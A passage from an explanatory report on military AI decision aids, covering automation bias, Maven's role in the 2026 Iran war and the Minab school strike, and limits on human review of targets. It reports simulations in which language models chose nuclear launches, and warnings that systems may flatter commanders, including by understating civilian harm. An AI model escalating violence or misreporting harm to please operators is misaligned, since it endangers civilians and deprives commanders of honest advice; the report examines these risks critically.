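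Touchent then varied the language of the prompt and the language of the model's reasoning separately, using Claude Sonnet with Alpha far ahead. When both were English, the model launched in 93% of runs. Keeping the English prompt but telling the model to reason in Japanese cut this to 37%. A Japanese prompt with English reasoning gave 80%, and Japanese for both gave 7%. The language of reasoning therefore mattered more than the language of the prompt. A faulty translation of the prompt can't explain the drop from 93% to 37%, because the prompt was in English in both cases.

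One possible cause is that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims. When Alpha was far ahead, Claude Sonnet used moral vocabulary in 80% of its Japanese answers and 43% of its English ones. Touchent could not inspect the models' training data, so this explanation is a guess.

The launch rates are no guide to a real crisis, because the prompt ruled out retaliation and told the model that its leaders expected to win. A comparison within English may be more useful to a headquarters. Claude Sonnet launched in 40% of runs when it had no instruction about the language of reasoning, and in 93% when told to reason in English, which it could have done anyway. A line like that could be included in a system's standing instructions, where a commander would never see it.

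### Advice that agrees with the commander

A commander who asks, "I'm inclined to use the ford, what do you think?" has given the software a preferred answer to repeat. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a system may give its operators the answers they want, for instance by understating civilian harm when an accurate estimate would complicate the mission. Schneider thinks the problem will be worse for authoritarian leaders, who distrust their officers and may replace them with AI agents designed to defer. Neither source gives figures for military systems.

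AI advice sometimes agrees with the commander by design. Ohlund said the tools in DASH 2 could rank their recommendations by the commander's intent. This ranking is useful once the commander has settled on an aim, but it won't show whether the aim makes sense, because plans that conflict with it will rank low.

A headquarters can test with little effort whether the system favors the option that the user seems to prefer. Two officers put the same question to it in separate sessions, one hinting at a preference for the ford and the other for the pontoon bridge. They repeat this a few times because answers vary even without a hint. If the recommendation follows the hint, the commander should give it little weight.

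### One model in many headquarters

Every US combatant command now has Maven, so a flaw in how it selects or ranks reports could affect all of them at once. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) calls the wider problem algorithmic monoculture. It argues that armed forces need people who see a situation differently, because some may recognise a deception or surprise that a shared model misses.

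They also warn that software can contain political choices that commanders don't know about. In the river example, somebody decided to score plans on time and vehicle losses and, perhaps without noticing, to leave out damage to the town.

Users of a shared platform may still use different models, since NATO's version of Maven can run models from several makers. How much a second model adds depends on the question. Jensen and colleagues compared all 28 possible pairs of the eight models they tested and found that 27 pairs differed significantly in their answers on escalation. No pair differed significantly on whether a state should seek nuclear weapons, because almost every answer was no.

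Headquarters that share a model may still receive conflicting advice. Suppose the model recommends the ford 80% of the time and the pontoon bridge 20% of the time. If two headquarters each ask once, there is a 32% chance that they get different recommendations, which would create a coordination problem. They would also share a blind spot about anything the model always leaves out.

### Using AI to widen the choice

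The same tools can show commanders options that an unaided staff would miss. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in DASH 2, told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft. A space-based sensor might do the job without endangering the aircraft. He valued such software for suggesting things "you wouldn't have otherwise thought of". Ohlund makes a similar case in Henley's account of DASH 3. A bomber may have several ways to approach a target, each with its own risks and refuelling or surveillance needs. Software can work through them all and keep the unused ones ready in case the situation changes.

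AI may also help when people are too tired to look for more options. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) lists a lighter mental load on commanders and staffs among AI's benefits. A 2024 essay in War Room, the Army War College's online journal, describes a hypothetical AI adviser that adds options to a list exhausted officers drew up in haste. The adviser also questions their assumptions about escalation, such as how an adversary would react to troops near its border.

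Models seem to have enough knowledge for that kind of conversation. In the U.S. Army War College's *Can AI Pass the US Army War College*, examiners gave both ChatGPT and Gemini an A-minus in an oral examination, and one of the questions they asked ChatGPT was about allied strategic options. But an examination tests general knowledge and argument. MA-Bench is a better guide to how models handle a particular set of documents, and the best model missed more than a third of its items.

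More options don't always give a commander a wider choice, because 300 plans for one target may be small variations on the same strike. A staff and its software can also miss the same thing. On 1 July 2025, Army strategists in training used Donovan to help plan a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor the software brought up Taiwan, which the scenario didn't mention. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot, by design, make that kind of connection. One exercise with a model from 2024 is weak evidence for such a broad claim, especially since the students missed Taiwan too. The students' final proposal was far less aggressive than the software's first recommendation, so they did not simply follow its advice.

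Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to think about a problem themselves before putting it to an AI system, which should reduce anchoring. At the river, the brigade staff could sketch two plans of its own before opening the software. The staff could then ask the software which assumption, if wrong, would most change its recommendation. A good answer would be that the garrison can't hold out for another day. All 12 of the software's plans depended on this assumption, and the staff could check it with one radio call.

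## When officers accept or reject machine advice

An officer has to decide how far to believe even a good briefing. Suppose the software labels some vehicles near the ford as enemy, while a lieutenant with night-vision glasses thinks they may be the garrison's own trucks. The lieutenant can make a mistake by trusting the software or by ignoring it.

### Two opposite mistakes

Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on bad advice, such as firing on friendly trucks because the screen labels them as enemy. It also leads to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. A sentry risks this kind of error if he stops watching the far bank because he trusts the software to report any movement there.

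Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is rejecting a machine's advice when following it would have been better. Reducing automation bias does not necessarily reduce aversion, because automation bias does harm when the machine is wrong and aversion does harm when it is right. Suppose the software labels 100 vehicles as friend or enemy and gets 90 right. An officer who rejects a label chooses the other one, so the officer makes an error by accepting any of the 10 wrong labels or rejecting any of the 90 correct ones.

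| Officer | Wrong labels accepted (of 10) | Correct labels rejected (of 90) | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every label | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Rejects half the labels at random | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Checks each label and can usually tell | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The second officer makes half as many errors from automation bias as the first, but five times as many mistakes overall. The kind of mistake matters too, since firing on a friendly truck may be much worse than letting an enemy one pass. But being able to tell good advice from bad is much better than being warier of all advice.

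More accurate software can make bad advice harder to catch. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen 200 correct labels in a row has little reason to check the next one.

### An experiment in nine countries

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Sweden. Participants used a short guide to an aircraft's features to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's.

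Each person had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds with either 10 or 7 seconds to look and some features partly or fully hidden. After the person answered, a "team member" usually gave advice, and the person could keep or change the answer. When there was no advice, the first answer stood. The adviser was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. It either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. Horowitz and Kahn randomised all of this, including whether the advice was right.

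The researchers expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people knew more about it, because beginners often know enough to feel confident but too little to see the limits. The results fitted this pattern. On an index that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience, the estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest scores, rose to a peak of 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the highest scores.

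This curve is only indirect evidence about automation bias, because it counts every changed answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. Few respondents scored at the top of the index, and only 25 of 9,016 got both knowledge questions fully right.

Some people with low practice scores changed their answers after AI advice. Among those who knew little about AI, about half of the changes corrected a mistake and the rest introduced one. Among those who knew the most, nearly 70% of the changes corrected a mistake.

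People who were less skilled at the task also changed their answers more often after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong did so more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every practice round right.

### The same task at West Point

In May 2025 the two researchers and Laura Resnick Samotin, of the US Military Academy at West Point, gave the same task to cadets. They invited 529 cadets on a required international relations course, offering a tiny amount of course credit, and 236 completed the task. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 nine-country survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

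The main comparison in *What is Human in Judgment?* is between cadets and the public in the easier rounds with AI advice, where a careful person could check the advice against the guide. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the public in 9.0%. The researchers classed 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the public's as rejections of correct advice. They concluded that whatever protected cadets from bad advice had not made them more willing to accept good advice.

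Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. Neither testing nor the type of adviser made a significant difference to the public sample. Giving more weight to a well-tested system is sensible in a real headquarters, but it did not help the cadets in this experiment because the advice was equally likely to be right however the researchers described the adviser.

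### What the percentages count

The round counts show that all four percentages are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether that advice was right or wrong. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so there should be about 524 such rounds (236 × 5 × 4/9). The researchers counted 516. The same calculation for the public gives 1,560, against a count of 1,592.

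Since the advice was wrong about half the time, the shares can be recalculated for the rounds in which each mistake was possible.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| As a share of rounds with wrong advice | About 8% | About 18% |
| Classed as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| As a share of rounds with correct advice | About 89% | About 90% |

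The researchers also ran a regression on the wrong-advice rounds alone, adjusting for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge of and attitudes towards AI. It estimated an 8.3% chance that a cadet would follow wrong advice (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and an 18.2% chance that a member of the public would (15.0% to 21.3%). These figures measure automation bias better than 3.9% and 9.0% do, because they cover only the rounds in which the AI was wrong.

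A more serious problem is that the 229 cases counted as aversion almost certainly include many rounds in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed. With only two possible answers, a person can reject correct advice only after giving a wrong first answer. If all 229 cases were real rejections, the cadets' first answers would have been wrong in at least 89% of the rounds with correct advice. Yet they got 77% right during practice, and time pressure is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

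The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. But if the count includes cases of agreement, it doesn't show that aversion was more common than automation bias, or that cadets and the public were equally averse.

### From cadets to commanders

The difference in automation bias is large, but its cause is uncertain. The researchers suggest that West Point's teaching about AI and decisions in war helped the cadets, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. In their regression, a person's background in AI made no significant difference. The cadets also came from one country instead of nine and took the test three years later, after ChatGPT had made AI far more familiar.

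The cadets' results may not apply to commanders. A colonel has more experience and a staff to consult, but may also be more tired and have more to lose. The task was also simple, with one right answer that a person could usually see within seconds, whereas an officer choosing between a ford and a pontoon bridge has no known right answer to check against.

Other features of the experiment could make automation bias look rarer than it would be in a headquarters. The AI was right only about half the time, and participants never saw a long run of good advice that might have led them to stop checking. They also had to answer before seeing the advice, whereas an officer whose map already shows the software's labels may never form an independent first opinion.

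The experiment did not test errors of omission, because people who received no advice had no chance to change their answers. So it can't show whether an officer would notice a threat the software had missed, or ask about a report it had left out of a briefing.

### What senior officers say they trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of a more senior group, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them aged 36 to 55. They read nine scenarios in which the Army used a new AI technology in a large war. The scenarios varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, and how many civilians died. Officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a range from 0 to 1.

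| Feature of the scenario | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Moderate precision | 0.59 |
| Maximum precision | 0.70 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Human and machine share control | 0.68 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |

Trust also fell when people operated the technology manually, so officers didn't simply want as much human control as possible. International regulation raised trust, while knowing that China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no significant difference. Lushenko argues that these answers contradict earlier claims that military personnel defer uncritically to machines.

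The survey results are weaker evidence about what officers would do. The scenarios gave the number of civilian deaths, which an officer doesn't yet know when deciding whether to accept a recommendation. Lushenko also acknowledges that the survey didn't recreate the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. An officer who distrusts autonomous weapons in a classroom might still accept a machine's target late at night, especially with little time to review it.

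### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had the Aegis combat system, which combines radar, computers and displays. *What is Human in Judgment?* uses the case to illustrate the harm that algorithm aversion can do. In its account, Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification, but the official record is more complicated.

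According to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that military jets also used. An operator on the ship briefly picked up an identification signal associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had left the equipment set to the airfield area. The crew then treated the airliner as an F-14.

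As the aircraft came closer, another operator repeatedly reported that it was descending towards the ship. The recorded data show that it was climbing steadily, and his own screen would have shown this. A medical team suggested that fatigue and stress had led him to see what he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The captain's main adviser on air threats passed on the reports without checking his own screen. He testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. The captain, who had less than a minute to make the final decision, fired on the aircraft.

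At least one nearby American ship had the same information and read it correctly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame*. An account quoted in Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History* explains the altitude error differently. In that account, the captain asked about the airliner by its old track number, which the computer had reassigned to an American jet that really was descending. If so, he received a correct report about the wrong aircraft, and the system's design was partly to blame.

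The case isn't a clean example of algorithm aversion, because the crew had no machine recommendation to reject. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the investigation that Aegis was never supposed to identify types of aircraft. It supplied accurate data and left that judgment to people. The crew relied too much on one electronic signal and then overlooked better data that contradicted it.

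Senior officers also disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crowe thought it unlikely to have determined the decision. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought the adviser's last report of a descent "may have been pivotal".

The comparison with today's AI has limits too. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, explains that Aegis follows fixed rules that engineers can trace, whereas developers train modern systems and can't reliably predict how they will behave in unfamiliar conditions. The crew could have found the aircraft's altitude by looking at a screen, but an officer with an AI-written summary may have no equally simple way to check it.

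### Training and displays that may help

The best-supported remedy is to have people question the advice and check it against separate evidence. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found that the most effective designs encourage this. At the river, the display could show the drone's photograph beside the label "enemy" so that the lieutenant can look at the trucks.

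A written explanation from the AI is a less reliable remedy, because one that is too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. If the AI wrongly labels something "enemy" and gives three fluent reasons, officers may find the label more convincing.

The cadets' behaviour suggests that officers would use information about how thoroughly a system has been tested. This information would be most useful as a record of results for the same kind of task, such as "right in 46 of 50 night-time cases". The label "extensively tested" alone gives an officer little idea when to overrule the system.

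Officers also need to know how good their own judgment is. In training, they could identify vehicles without help, see their scores and then repeat the exercise with AI advice. Lyell and Coiera's finding about consistently accurate systems suggests that instructors should make some of that advice wrong. Instructors could also suppress some alerts to test for errors of omission. These are reasonable inferences from the research, but neither the nine-country study nor the West Point study tested such training.

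After the Vincennes investigation, Crowe suggested that the ship's large screens, which couldn't display altitude in real time, show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He also wanted crucial information to stand out, and officers to confirm important reports that arrived just before firing. These changes address errors the crew made, but a single accident can't show how well they would work.

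Practice under stress also matters, because an officer who checks a photograph carefully in a classroom may not do so when gunboats are closing in. Shortly after the shootdown, the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* reported that the General Accounting Office, which audits US government programmes, had criticised the stress training for Aegis operators. Crist suggested adding measures of human performance to battle simulations to see how crews cope with overload.

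An armed force can also encourage automation bias through its procedures. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air-defence system was involved in two accidents that killed three friendly airmen. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who led the Army's later work on operator vigilance, attributes the accidents to a mix of human and machine failures. Horowitz and Kahn point to an error by an automated decision aid and an established practice of using automated settings by default.

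*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. It concludes that organisations can use similar technology very differently, and that their doctrine, training and certification can build in automation bias. Efforts to reduce the bias can succeed, but accidents remain possible.

A 2023 declaration, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls for training that helps personnel understand military AI and reduces automation bias. A headquarters that adopts this or any other remedy should count both how often its staff accept bad advice and how often they reject good advice. If it measured only the first, it could improve its score by teaching staff to reject more advice of every kind.

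### Whether long reliance erodes judgment

Some critics worry that officers who use AI for years will lose the ability to judge its advice. Handing mental work to a machine is called cognitive offloading. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* treats relying too much on the machine, even when other evidence contradicts it, as the main danger in human-machine teams.

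Some argue that relying on software erodes officers' skill, because officers learn judgment by making decisions and seeing what goes wrong. If software drafts most plans, they get less of this practice and become worse at spotting bad plans. They then rely on the software more and practise even less. The loss may stay hidden until the software fails or the enemy cuts off access to it.

In the nine-country experiment, people who were worse at the task changed their answers more often after AI advice, which gives limited support to one step of this argument. But the experiment compared different people at one time, so it can't show that anyone's skill had declined. The West Point study didn't follow the same people over months or years either.

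Experienced officers don't always check well either. The air-threat adviser on the Vincennes was experienced and highly qualified, but he didn't look at his screen.

AI could also give officers more practice. For example, a staff could rehearse ten river crossings in the time it used to take to plan one. Lushenko cites some proponents who expect AI to increase the need for human judgment, and research in which people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. On tasks where the AI is clearly better, a human check could make results worse, and losing the skill might matter little as long as the software keeps working. But "better" is hard to define for choices such as how many soldiers a crossing is worth, and the commander still needs judgment to make them.

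An armed force could test whether its officers are losing skill by having a brigade staff plan several operations each year with the software and several without it. Outside officers could grade the plans without knowing which were which. If the unaided plans got worse from year to year while those of similar staffs with less access to AI did not, that would be good evidence of a loss of skill.

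## What wartime targeting shows about time for human checks

Even officers who are good at judging machine advice need time to do it. The US air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the best recent evidence of how much time they get in a large war, although many of the facts remain secret.

### Maven in the war with Iran

US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, ran the campaign, called Operation Epic Fury. On 11 March its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirmed that the command was using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data. The more detailed accounts come mostly from anonymous sources. According to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), the Maven Smart System suggested targets during planning, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. AI tools also evaluated strikes afterwards. Klare's *AI Plays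 Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that, according to senior officials, Maven also helped to choose weapons.

Anthropic's language model Claude powered part of the Maven system, but The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude did not directly create targets. Much of the gain in speed came simply from doing the work in one program. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes how staff plan a strike in Maven by clicking and dragging, which turns hours or days of work into minutes.

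By 11 March, the twelfth day, US forces had hit 5,500 targets, an average of about 460 a day. This average doesn't show how long anyone spent checking a target, because staff did not have to find and approve that many new ones each day. The United States had spent decades preparing targets for a possible war with Iran, and planners added hundreds more in the weeks before the attack.

Cooper said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In the usual procedure, a former senior defence official told the Post, staff nominate a target, legal advisers review it, and a three-star commander (a lieutenant general or vice admiral) normally approves it, though a sensitive target can go higher. Outsiders have had little chance to confirm that this happened every time. In NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*, Mike Rogers, who chairs the House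 Armed Services Committee, said he lacked the detail to know whether a person always approved strikes.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajarah Tayyiba primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media put the dead at 168 children and 14 adults. Other counts are somewhat lower, but all exceed 150. The strike was part of the background to the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, described below.

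The building had once belonged to an Iranian naval base. Satellite images that the Post analysed show that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015 and that the building had its own entrances by early 2016. An outdoor play area appears on Google Earth from 2017. The building was still on a US target list in 2026. One person familiar with the strike told the Post that the list identified it as a factory, while another knew only of an arms depot in the same area.

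Within a week of the strike, two stages of official damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible, according to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. A preliminary investigation found that Central Command had used coordinates based on old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. The military then opened a formal investigation, which Michigan Public (2026) said would include interviews with everyone from the planners to those who carried out the strike.

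Later reports suggest that people had chances to catch the error. Kaine (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary in July that an analyst had reportedly questioned the intelligence as early as 2019, but that the military kept revalidating the school as a target. Cohen's sources said senior commanders, rushing to supply targets at the start of the war, bypassed database warnings that intelligence on Iranian targets was badly out of date. The sources said the commanders did this for "expediency" and that it contributed directly to the strike.

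The full findings remained unpublished in July. An officer from outside Central Command had submitted a first version in April, and Central Command had kept it. The DIA had not begun the third stage of damage assessment, a deeper review of all the intelligence. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike, while a US official said the independent investigation had replaced the review. President Trump accepted that old intelligence might have played a part but doubted that any report could be conclusive. The public still does not know who approved the school as a target.

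### Whether AI contributed

No public evidence shows that an AI system picked the school. The former defence official who spoke to the Post would have been surprised if the site had not already been on a target list. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause, and Semafor's sources blamed people who had left stale data in the records that Maven used. Those sources may want to protect a system the Pentagon depends on, but the building's history supports their account. It had its own walls and entrances before Project Maven began in 2017, so the record could have become wrong without AI.

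Maven may still have passed the error on. If the school was in the data it received, the software could have ranked and displayed it like any other target. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says the alerts about old intelligence were in the Pentagon's target-development platform, but it is unclear whether the commanders saw them in Maven.

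AI could also have contributed by making a faster pace possible. Three people familiar with vetting told the Post that older targets may not have received an updated check, given the speed and scale of the operation. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI can amplify existing failures without causing the original mistake. Lawfare blames Pentagon practice and cites an August 2021 strike in Afghanistan that killed ten civilians after American forces misidentified them. Both arguments are plausible. Commanders chose the pace, and nobody outside the military can tell whether they would have chosen a slower one without Maven.

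### The September hearing on speed

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control, because AI's growing role in identifying and recommending targets leaves less time to intervene. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that their concern went beyond weapons that select and engage targets themselves. They very probably spoke at the hearing of Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, where the five witnesses included Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch and Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment.

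At a Council on Foreign Relations event, Feldstein said the Iran war was unique in its scale, particularly in AI targeting. Human Rights Watch (2026) wants a moratorium to last until, among other things, the speed and scale of military AI stay "within the cognitive capacities of users". Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) says that people lose control when they rely on a system too much or cannot see how it reached its result.

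Officials argued for speed on other occasions. Cooper said AI lets leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react", and people familiar with Maven told the Post that it had reduced Iran's ability to strike back. If they are right, slow checks also lead to deaths, because a missile launcher that hasn't been hit can still fire. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that in April Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators the United States had to stay ahead in AI and named targeting cycles among its uses.

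Some targeting experts also expect AI to improve the checks themselves. The Decoder describes one idea, which is to automatically compare target records with public services such as Google Maps and send anything odd to a person. In September, The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reported that Central Command had tightened its procedures and was using AI more to verify intelligence. No results are public yet.

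Cooper's assurance and the critics' warning can both be true, since a person can make every final decision and still have too little time to notice a mistake. It would help to know how long reviewers spent on each target and how many they rejected, but neither figure appears to be public.

### How many minutes a reviewer has

Software lets a small staff handle a very large number of targets. According to a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and only 20 people to perform comparably to a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. The corps also cut the time needed to target accurately by a factor of 100.

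The comparison predates the war with Iran and covers one corps. It also measures how well a cell produces targets. Some of the 2,000 people may have noticed mistakes while doing work that software now does, so equal output doesn't show that 20 people can check each target as carefully.

An invented example shows what happens to review time. Suppose 20 reviewers each work one 12-hour shift a day:

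20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 minutes of review.

Reviewers whose shifts total 240 hours a day have 14.4 minutes for each decision if they face 1,000 a day, and 2.9 minutes if they face 5,000. These are upper limits because they assume that reviewers take no breaks and that only one person reviews each decision.

| Assumption | 1,000 decisions | 5,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer per decision, no breaks | 14.4 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
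| A quarter of each shift goes on breaks and handovers | 10.8 minutes | 2.2 minutes |
| The same breaks, and two reviewers per decision | 5.4 minutes | 1.1 minutes |

Decisions may also arrive in bursts. If 500 arrive within two hours, even 20 reviewers working at the same time have only 4.8 minutes for each.

A headquarters could save time by concentrating on doubtful cases. Suppose 500 of 5,000 targets carry a warning about old intelligence and get 20 minutes each. That uses 10,000 minutes and leaves about one minute for each of the other 4,500. The method works only if the warnings cover the right targets and commanders act on them. According to CNN, commanders failed to act on such warnings before the Minab strike.

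### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The dispute over review time began before the Iran war. In Gaza, Israel's military used two decision-support systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants. Press accounts generally associate Gospel with buildings and Lavender with people. Yuval Abraham's 2024 +972 Magazine article on Lavender is among the documents submitted to the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission.

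In Common Dreams (2026), one expert summed up the critics' account as saying that reviewers approved each target in 20 seconds, with an accepted error rate of 10%. At that speed, the 20 reviewers in the example could approve 43,200 targets a day. Drawing on a 2024 article by Dwoskin, *What is Human in Judgment?* says the early reports that reviewers had only seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use instead reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement, the orders stating when, where and how force may be used.

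Neither version has strong support here, since one comes from a single expert's summary and the other from a footnote. But the disagreement matters, because a longer review would help much less with a low threshold than with a hasty check.

Suppose software scores men on how likely they are to be fighters. With a cut-off of 90%, it lists 1,000 men, 50 of whom are civilians. Commanders who want more targets lower the cut-off to 70%, and the list grows to 4,000 men, including 800 civilians. The same 20 reviewers now have 3.6 minutes for each man instead of 14.4, and 16 times as many mistakes to find. Even a reviewer who spends an hour on one man and decides he is 75% likely to be a fighter has to approve him as a target, because 75% is above the commanders' cut-off.

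The two accounts of Lavender could both be partly true, because a low threshold puts more names on the list, which leaves less time to review each one.

### What a check needs besides time

Lack of time can't fully explain the Minab strike. If the reports about the analyst are right, the military had more than six years to correct the record.

A reviewer needs evidence that is independent of the recommendation's source. Semafor points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones. An officer who checked the target's label in Maven against the DIA's record might have found that the two matched because both contained the same old mistake.

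Suppose a check catches 80% of wrong targets. If a second check is equally good and fully independent, 4 of every 100 wrong targets get past both. If the second check relies on the same record and misses whatever the first one missed, 20 get past both, and the second check has raised confidence without catching any more wrong targets.

Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports on a bill that would require the military to check AI-generated targets against a source that doesn't use AI. That check is a sensible precaution against a model's errors, but it might not have saved the school, because an old database is also a source that doesn't use AI. A stronger rule would require recent evidence from a separate origin, such as a new photograph, and would also apply to targets that people chose.

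Reviewers also need real freedom to refuse. They have little if a strike goes ahead by default when the review time expires, if their superior has promised a certain number of strikes by morning, or if they must explain refusals in writing but not approvals. Automation bias adds to the pressure because agreeing with the system is already easier. A safer default is to hold the strike until someone has checked the target, except when there is an immediate threat to friendly forces or civilians.

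A refusal must also have an effect. At Minab, somebody apparently exercised judgment about the target in 2019, but it stayed on the list. Kaine asked how analysts can formally report doubts about a target and what review follows. In June Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the congressional defence committees to ensure that people who approve targets have the time and information for genuine judgment.

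Specialists in preventing civilian harm could give such doubts more weight. Current and former staff of the Pentagon's civilian harm prevention programme told ProPublica they thought a stronger team could have made a difference in Iran, but that nobody can know whether it would have avoided the casualties.

A refusal rate near zero among the people who review targets can be a warning sign. It doesn't prove that they approve everything blindly, because earlier steps may have removed the bad targets. A headquarters could find out how many errors reviewers catch by planting known ones in an exercise run at wartime pace.

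### Telling a misread order from other failures

A strike on the wrong building may look the same whatever caused it, but the cause affects the remedy and who is responsible. Suppose the company commander at the river orders a system to find enemy guns within range of the crossing and to leave the town alone.

| Cause | What happens | Would more review time help? |
|---|---|---|
| Misread order | The system takes "the town" to mean only its houses and proposes a gun beside the school | Yes, if the reviewer knows what the commander meant |
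| Faulty data | A three-year-old record lists a gun position where there is now a clinic | Only if the reviewer has newer evidence |
| Bad threshold | The commander accepts targets that are 60% likely to be guns, and many turn out to be tractors | Very little, because the targets meet the standard |
| Order carried out as given | The commander drops the ban on the town, and the system correctly finds a gun there | Only if the reviewer can object to the order itself |

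A back-brief is a good remedy for a misread order, but it would not reveal an out-of-date record.

The public evidence on Minab fits faulty data best. Nothing published so far suggests that software misinterpreted commanders' intent. The reported decision to bypass the warnings is closer to a bad threshold, since it meant accepting older intelligence than the database's alerts allowed. The unpublished investigation would have to show, among other things, whether the commanders had the authority to do so.

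## Changing or stopping an order after an agent has begun

An agent can read an order correctly, start well and still do the wrong thing if the order goes out of date. In the invented river crossing, the brigade commander sends eight armed drones at 0100 to destroy enemy guns within range of the ford. At 0140 the garrison to the east breaks out on its own. The brigade no longer needs to cross, but the drones are still searching for guns to destroy.

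### How a good start goes wrong

The situation can change before the agent arrives. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. US policy is unclear on whether the swarm may then hunt them one by one. A person approved an attack on the formation, but the software would have to judge which tanks still belong to it.

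A change of purpose is harder for an agent to detect, because its cameras may show nothing new. The guns near the ford are still there at 0140, and the drones can learn only from a message that the guns no longer matter. That message may reach only six of the eight drones. It may also be incomplete, since "stop looking for guns" doesn't cover what a drone already diving at one should do. A change order should name the order it replaces, repeat the limits that still apply and cover half-finished tasks. Each drone should confirm that it has received the new order.

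The commander's information can also be out of date. If a drone flying at 60 km/h last reported five minutes ago, the map may show it 5 km from its real position. An order to hold position could then leave it circling over the town. In the casualty-transport story by Hepworth and colleagues, the commander approves the detour when the vehicle is already partway along it. A refusal at that point might have delayed the patient more than the detour did.

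### Decisions to make before launch

A commander who may lose contact with an agent has to decide beforehand what it may do alone, what ends its authority, which actions need fresh approval, and what it should do when uncertain.

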